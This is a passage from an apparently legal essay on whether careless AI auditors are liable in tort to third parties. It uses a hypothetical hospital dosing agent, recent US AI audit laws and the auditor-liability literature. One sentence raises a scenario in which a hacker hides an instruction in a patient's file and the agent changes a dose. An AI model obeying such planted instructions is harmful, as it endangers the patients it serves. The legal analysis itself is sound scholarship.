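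Three years later, in *Perrett v. Collins and Others* (1998), the Court of Appeal refused to apply this reasoning to an injured person. An inspector had approved the construction of an aircraft that an amateur assembled from a kit, and a flying association had certified it as fit to fly. The propeller did not match the gearbox, and the aircraft crashed and injured a passenger. The court held that the inspector and the association owed the passenger a duty of care. Lord Justice Hobhouse wrote that *Marc Rich* was not relevant to personal injury.

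The patient is much more like the passenger than the cargo owner. She has not agreed to share the risk of dosing errors with the hospital the way merchants and shipowners share the risk of a sinking. In the United States, even the cargo owner might have had a better chance of recovering damages, because section 324A protects a third person's property as well as their body.

But bodily injury does not always create a duty. In *Sutradhar v Natural Environment Research Council* (2006), a man in Bangladesh who had drunk water contaminated with arsenic sued a British research body whose geologists had tested well water there without checking for arsenic. The House of Lords found the claim hopeless, according to InforMEA, an environmental law database. The geologists had no connection with the drinking water program, nobody had asked them whether the water was safe to drink, and their report listed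 the substances they had tested for. The same reasoning would help protect an evaluator from liability if it published research on a general-purpose model and a hospital later used the model to set doses.

### The patient's claim against the auditor

The patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. No court is known to have decided such a claim against an AI auditor, but section 311 fits the duty element of her claim well. The auditor knew that the hospital group would receive its report, and it should have expected a mistake about a medical agent to endanger patients. She would have more trouble if the auditor had tested the agent for office work and the hospitals had later given it access to prescriptions.

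Section 324A also requires that the auditor should have recognized its service as necessary to protect patients. Testing whether the agent gets doses right would probably qualify, but reviewing the developer's privacy policy would not. Condition (b) is unlikely to help an injured patient if the developer hired the auditor as an extra check and kept responsibility for its own testing.

To prove breach, an injured person must show that a reasonably careful auditor would have done better. Accountants can be judged against detailed standards, and one guide to them that the California Supreme Court mentioned runs to more than 1,000 pages. AI auditors have no equivalent, and even terms such as "fairness" have no settled meaning, as Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers*.

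Without standards, much would depend on expert witnesses and on what the auditor had said it would do. If it reported tests it never ran, breach would be easy to prove. If it tested 1,000 realistic prescriptions and none triggered the flaw, the patient would have to show that a careful auditor would have chosen different ones. The Lords saw a similar problem in *Sutradhar*, since experts at the time thought it unnecessary to test the water for arsenic. The lack of standards can hurt auditors too, because they cannot defend themselves by showing that they followed an accepted procedure.

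An AI auditor might read only the developer's documents and never run the agent. European courts disagreed about a similar problem after the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants with industrial silicone that was not approved for medical use. PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland as its notified body, an organization that assesses whether products meet EU requirements. In *Schmitt v. TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the claimant argued that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections. She also said that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud, much as the 17 invoices might have done in *Ultramares*.

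The EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine individual devices or review business records, but they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court said these duties were meant to protect patients, but it left the question of when patients could sue to national law.

German and French courts then reached opposite conclusions. Langenbucher reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that TÜV had done what the law required and could rely on PIP's documents. French courts found that TÜV had negligently issued certificates without enough checking, which made compensation possible for thousands of victims. EU rules now require unannounced visits, and the German court has since accepted that injured people may be able to sue notified bodies in tort, depending on the facts.

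As with financial claims, an AI auditor that only reviews documents can reduce its risk by saying so clearly. Under section 324A, this disclaimer also limits the service the auditor has undertaken to provide. But a seal that reads "safe for clinical use" would undermine the disclaimer, because a court could infer from the seal, as in *Hanberry*, that the auditor had examined the product itself. Langenbucher expects people to read narrow AI certificates as approval of the whole product, so a disclaimer next to the seal would protect the auditor better than one on page 40.

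### Would a better audit have prevented the injury?

Causation may be the hardest part of the claim. The patient must show that a careful audit would, more likely than not, have prevented her injury. The auditor would have had to find the flaw, and someone would have had to act on the finding. Suppose careful testing had an 80% chance of finding the flaw and, if it did, there was a 70% chance that the developer or the hospital group would have prevented the injury. The combined probability is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, just above the 50% threshold. If the second figure were 60%, the combined probability would be 48% and her claim would fail. Juries do not usually calculate like this, but evidence that is fairly strong at each step may still not be enough overall.

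Many AI evaluators cannot stop a release, but their reports can still be decisive. In *Perrett*, the aircraft could not legally fly without a certificate. The surveyor in *Marc Rich* had no such power over the ship, but the trial judge thought the owner was very unlikely to sail against the surveyor's advice, because doing so would have jeopardized its insurance and mortgage. The Lords ruled against the cargo owner for other reasons, so the judge's point about influence remains useful. The patient could look for similar pressures on the developer or hospital group, such as an insurer that required a favorable audit.

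The auditor might reply that the developer would have released the agent anyway. A jury might believe this if the developer had released earlier versions despite bad test results. But the auditor would also have to address what the hospital group would have done. If the hospitals had read about dosing errors, they might have refused to buy the agent or had a pharmacist approve every change. If the developer could keep a bad report secret, the hospitals might never have seen it. Even then, they might have refused to buy an agent without an audit report.

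The auditor would have a stronger defense if the developer had changed the agent after the audit. It could then argue that the version it tested was not the one that injured the patient, just as Underwriters' Laboratories blamed the way the extinguisher was made and not its design. The patient would have to show that the flaw was already there when the auditor tested the agent.

Now suppose the agent changed the dose because a hacker had hidden an instruction in the patient's file. In *Bily*, the California Supreme Court noted that Mississippi's highest court had ruled for an auditor because the loss resulted from a crime committed after the audit. But under section 449 of the Restatement (Second), a third party's crime does not excuse a defendant who was negligent precisely because such a crime was likely. An auditor that had agreed to test whether outsiders could manipulate the agent was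 supposed to look for exactly this danger, so it would have a much weaker defense than one that had agreed to test only for accidental errors.

If the patient proves all this, she can claim her medical costs, lost earnings and compensation for her pain. The contract may cap the auditor's liability to the developer at the auditor's $500,000 fee, but the patient never agreed to that cap. The California Court of Appeal rejected a related argument in *Hanberry*, where Hearst had offered only a replacement or a refund.

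The patient would probably sue the developer and the hospital group along with the auditor. If a jury found the auditor 10% responsible for her $3 million loss, the auditor would owe $300,000 in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. In a state that lets her collect the full amount from any defendant, the auditor might have to pay all $3 million and then try to recover $2.7 million from the others, which would be difficult if the developer had gone bankrupt.

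## Whether AI auditors should answer to the public

Courts made most of the rules described so far, and legislatures can change them. Illinois and California both passed laws on AI audits in 2026, but neither state decided whether a member of the public can sue a careless AI auditor.

### What the new laws settle

Illinois was the third state to pass a safety law for large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028 and apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's safety requirements, which include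 following its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

Under the Act, only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only developers have to pay them, so an auditor that does careless work faces no penalty under the Act. The Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but it preserves their existing rights, so a misled bank or an injured patient can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

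California's governor signed two related bills on September 9, 2026. From 2029, one of them, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), will allow only registered auditors to sell or conduct audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must be independent and competent, and must keep their evidence for at least 10 years. The state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the attorney general. The law has no clause on liability to outsiders and does not require insurance.

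A claimant could still use AB 1405, which requires the auditor to sign a statement that it followed the law's requirements. An auditor that signed without doing the work could face a fraud claim, as Touche, Niven did. The law's list of duties would also help a claimant show what a careful auditor does. But someone suing for negligence would have to prove that the auditor owed them a duty. In California, *Bily* limits that duty to intended users when the loss is financial, and AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report only to the client.

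The other California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to use them. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause concerns suits against those who develop, modify or use AI, so it does not protect auditors from liability or expose them to it. It may still bring careless audits to light, because a developer that relies on a favorable audit in court gives the injured person a reason to challenge it, even if they never sue the auditor.

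Congress may go further in protecting auditors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal center would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one for audits twice a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The draft also includes a liability shield for IVOs, as IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports. A broad shield could block the injured patient's claim as well as the bank's.

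The White House has relied on promises instead. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company will have an outside auditor assess its internal controls, and a committee of its board will evaluate the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A voluntary pact cannot change tort law, but this one might affect how courts apply it, because an auditor that writes for a committee of its client's board can argue that outsiders were never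 its intended readers.

### Does a compulsory audit create a public duty?

Under the public-duty exception to section 552, an AI auditor could be liable to everyone the audit requirement was meant to protect. The usual example of someone with a public duty is an official such as a records clerk, but the Restatement's commentary extends the exception to private companies that must file information for the public's benefit.

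A claimant could argue that SB 315 creates a duty to the public. The Act directly requires the auditor to produce a report and the lead auditor to sign it, and it requires the developer to publish the report, which suggests that the public is meant to use it. The auditor would reply that it took the job by choice, gave its report to its client and had no duty to publish anything. A court could decide either way.

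The claimant's bigger problem is the purpose of the duty. The Act deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It does not count a fall in the value of shares as property damage. A court would probably conclude that the audit is not meant to protect a bank making a loan or a small business choosing software. The $100 million that the 50,000 small firms lost in the worked example is only a tenth of the Act's $1 billion threshold. The exception would fit the victims of a catastrophe best, and those with physical injuries could already sue for negligent undertaking.

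Under section 30.1 of the Illinois Public Accounting Act (225 ILCS 450/30.1), a non-client can sue an accountant only for fraud or intentional misrepresentation, or if the accountant knew that one of the client's main aims was for the work to benefit or influence that non-client. Accountants can further limit their liability by naming the intended readers in writing and sending them a copy.

The statute covers people and firms licensed or authorized to practice under that Act, so it does not cover an AI testing company without an accounting license. An accounting firm doing the same audit could claim the statute's protection, though a claimant might dispute whether testing AI models is an accountant's professional service. Two auditors could therefore face different rules for the same mistake, which is hard to justify.

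The unlicensed auditor would not necessarily be liable to everyone. In *Rozny v. Marnul* (1969), the Illinois Supreme Court let homebuyers sue a surveyor over an inaccurate survey that someone else had ordered, partly because the error could have harmed only a small group, and usually only one member of it. The hospital group could make a similar argument, but the 50,000 small firms could not.

### The case for wider liability

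Supporters of wider liability can argue that developers choose and pay their auditors, that the public relies on the audit results, and that auditors' concern for their reputation is not enough to keep them careful.

The worry that payment will bias auditors is well founded. SB 315 bans fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year. Langenbucher points out that a new firm with no reputation to lose may rationally attract clients with overly positive certificates. Established firms have more to lose, but they may also sell consulting services to the companies they audit.

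The best evidence comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. The researchers randomly selected 233 plants for a new system. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool and sent a second team to repeat some of the auditor's measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates such as soot, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants under it reduced their pollution.

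The experiment strongly supports the claim that letting companies pay their own auditors corrupts the audits. It does not show that liability would fix the problem, because it gave the plants' neighbors no new right to sue. The researchers also changed several things at once, including who hired the auditors and who checked them, so it is hard to tell which change mattered most.

Some of this should carry over to AI. A second team could rerun an auditor's tests on the same version of a model, much as the researchers repeated the pollution readings. It would be harder to check a judgment that a developer's safety plan is adequate. Random assignment would also be less useful, because there are few large developers and few auditors qualified to examine them.

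Public reliance is a weaker argument for liability. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the US Supreme Court called the auditor of a public company's accounts a "public watchdog" that owes its ultimate allegiance to creditors, stockholders and investors. But the case was about whether the tax authorities could see an auditor's papers, not who could sue the auditor. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US federal agency, has asked whether AI auditors should be "public fiduciaries". A fiduciary must put someone else's interests first. A state could enforce such a duty by revoking the license of an auditor that hid a danger to please its client, without making the auditor pay everyone who read its report.

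The public may also rely on an audit for more than it covers, as Langenbucher expects with narrow AI certificates. A reader of an Illinois audit could easily take "substantially complied" to mean "safe". If auditors had to pay for such misunderstandings, they would add warnings to everything or stop publishing. Precise warnings are useful, and AB 1405 already requires auditors to describe what they could not assess, but vague warnings make a report less informative without improving the audit. Nonprofits that publish free evaluations might stop, since they have no fees to offset the risk.

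Concern for reputation keeps auditors careful only if people can tell when an auditor has failed. A missed flaw may cause no visible harm for years, and redactions can make a bad audit look like a good one. Langenbucher adds that one client's fees can matter more to an auditor than its wider reputation. These are good reasons to want another form of discipline.

Financial gatekeepers are private parties, such as auditors, whose approval others rely on. Some scholars have proposed holding them strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. Under this proposal, the client could not bargain away an outsider's claim, and courts would not have to decide what a careful audit would have been. Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI auditors because the laws are vague and still changing, which would make lawsuits expensive and their outcomes hard for insurers to predict.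 Langenbucher also argues that cautious auditors would push clients to do more than the law requires, and that an auditor with limited access is often not the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply.

Most of this argument does not apply to liability for negligence, because an auditor that took reasonable care would owe nothing. The lack of standards is a problem under both rules. Under negligence, a court must decide how a careful auditor tests for bias when experts disagree. Strict liability avoids that question, but the court must still decide whether a certificate that called the system "fair" was false, which is no easier.

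Lawmakers have mostly avoided strict liability, even after accounting scandals. When the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the caps on auditors' liability to their clients and removed them for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. The United States responded to Enron's collapse mainly by creating a new regulator for auditors and restricting the consulting work they could do for clients.

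The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade associations opposed AB 1405 in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They called for a framework that would make AI auditors "subject to reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence. They did not specify who should be able to sue, and their members would be the auditors' clients, who can already sue under their contracts. But they also wanted standards that would let shareholders, the public and the courts rely on audit reports, which is close to what supporters of wider liability want. They also called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", and heavy liability is unlikely to help it grow.

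Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that financial auditors were more likely to warn that a distressed client might fail if the client was in a state where auditors faced greater liability. This suggests that liability changes what auditors write, but more warnings can mean either better audits or more hedging. Honigsberg, Rajgopal and Srinivasan (2020), in *The Changing Landscape of Auditors' Liability*, found that shareholder suits against auditors became less common after Congress restricted securities suits in 1995, and that courts dismissed more of them. Fears of ruinous litigation may therefore be somewhat out of date for accountants, but accountants have had decades to develop standards and insurance, and AI auditors have not.

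### Who is left to sue if an audit protects the developer

Some proposals would use audits to protect developers from lawsuits, which would make the auditor's own liability much more important. Under the first version of SB 813, in March 2025, certification of an AI product by a state-designated private body would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

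The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The family could sue neither the company nor the developer, and the bill's only penalty for the certifier was losing its designation. The committee did not discuss whether the family could sue the certifier for negligent undertaking, but it read the defense as protecting "any party", which might include the certifier.

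Neither answer is attractive. If the certifier were protected too, the family would probably get nothing. Otherwise, the certifier might have to pay for the whole loss, including the part caused by a company that ignored obvious danger. Few auditors would take on the work on those terms at an affordable price.

The bill's author agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified product had taken due care. The final law treats an audit only as relevant evidence.

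Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a narrower exchange. Private bodies authorized by the government would certify developers that opt in, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. The patient in the worked example could still sue the developer, because a flaw in the agent caused her overdose. If she had instead been harmed because a customer used a certified model to attack the hospital's computers, she might have claims only against the hospital group, perhaps the certifier, and the attacker, who probably could not pay.

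| Rule | Patient v. developer | Patient v. hospital group | Patient v. auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Only for intentional misconduct | Only for intentional misconduct | Unclear |
| SB 813, agreed amendment | Yes, if she overcomes the presumption | Yes | Possibly |
| SB 813 as enacted | Yes, but the audit is evidence | Yes | Possibly |
| Ball's proposal | Yes, unless a customer's misuse caused the injury | Yes | Possibly |

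### Caps, insurance, licensing and pooled funding

A cap would make liability to a wider group easier to insure. Suppose an insurer thinks 1% of audits like the one in the worked example will lead to a successful claim. If a claim could reach $125 million, the expected cost could be as high as $1.25 million per audit, more than twice the auditor's $500,000 fee. If the law capped liability at ten times the fee, or $5 million, the expected cost would be at most $50,000.

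The drawback is that $5 million would cover only a small share of the losses. If all the users in the example won, a small firm that had lost $2,000 would get $80. A cap tied to the fee would also favor auditors that do cheap, superficial work, so a fixed minimum would be better. The cap should not apply to bodily injury, or patients would have to share a limited sum with banks.

Compulsory insurance would help people collect from a small auditor, but only if they had a valid claim. The EU's AI Act requires the notified bodies that assess certain high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance. Langenbucher thinks this insurance more likely covers claims by the companies they assess than claims by the public. In the United States, an insurance requirement without any wider duty would mainly benefit injured people and intended users. While the field is young, the requirement could also amount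 to a ban if insurers refused to cover AI auditors.

Licensing can stop a bad auditor before anyone has a loss to sue over. AB 1405 is a modest version, because the state can investigate only if someone reports a violation, and auditors must follow recognized standards only where suitable ones exist. New York City's rules are weaker. They require independent bias audits of some hiring software but no license for the auditors, and neither system compensates anyone for losses.

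Pooled funding addresses the conflict of interest most directly. Anthropic has proposed that governments explore licensing evaluators and either fund them or arrange a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer for money. The Gujarat experiment supports this approach, especially if someone other than the developer also chooses the auditor and a second team rechecks part of the work. SB 315 lets developers choose their auditors, so Illinois would have to amend it to test the full system. Pooled funding with rechecks has stronger evidence than wider liability for financial loss, and it does not expose auditors to claims they cannot predict. But it does not compensate a patient injured by a careless audit, so it does not justify taking away her right to sue.
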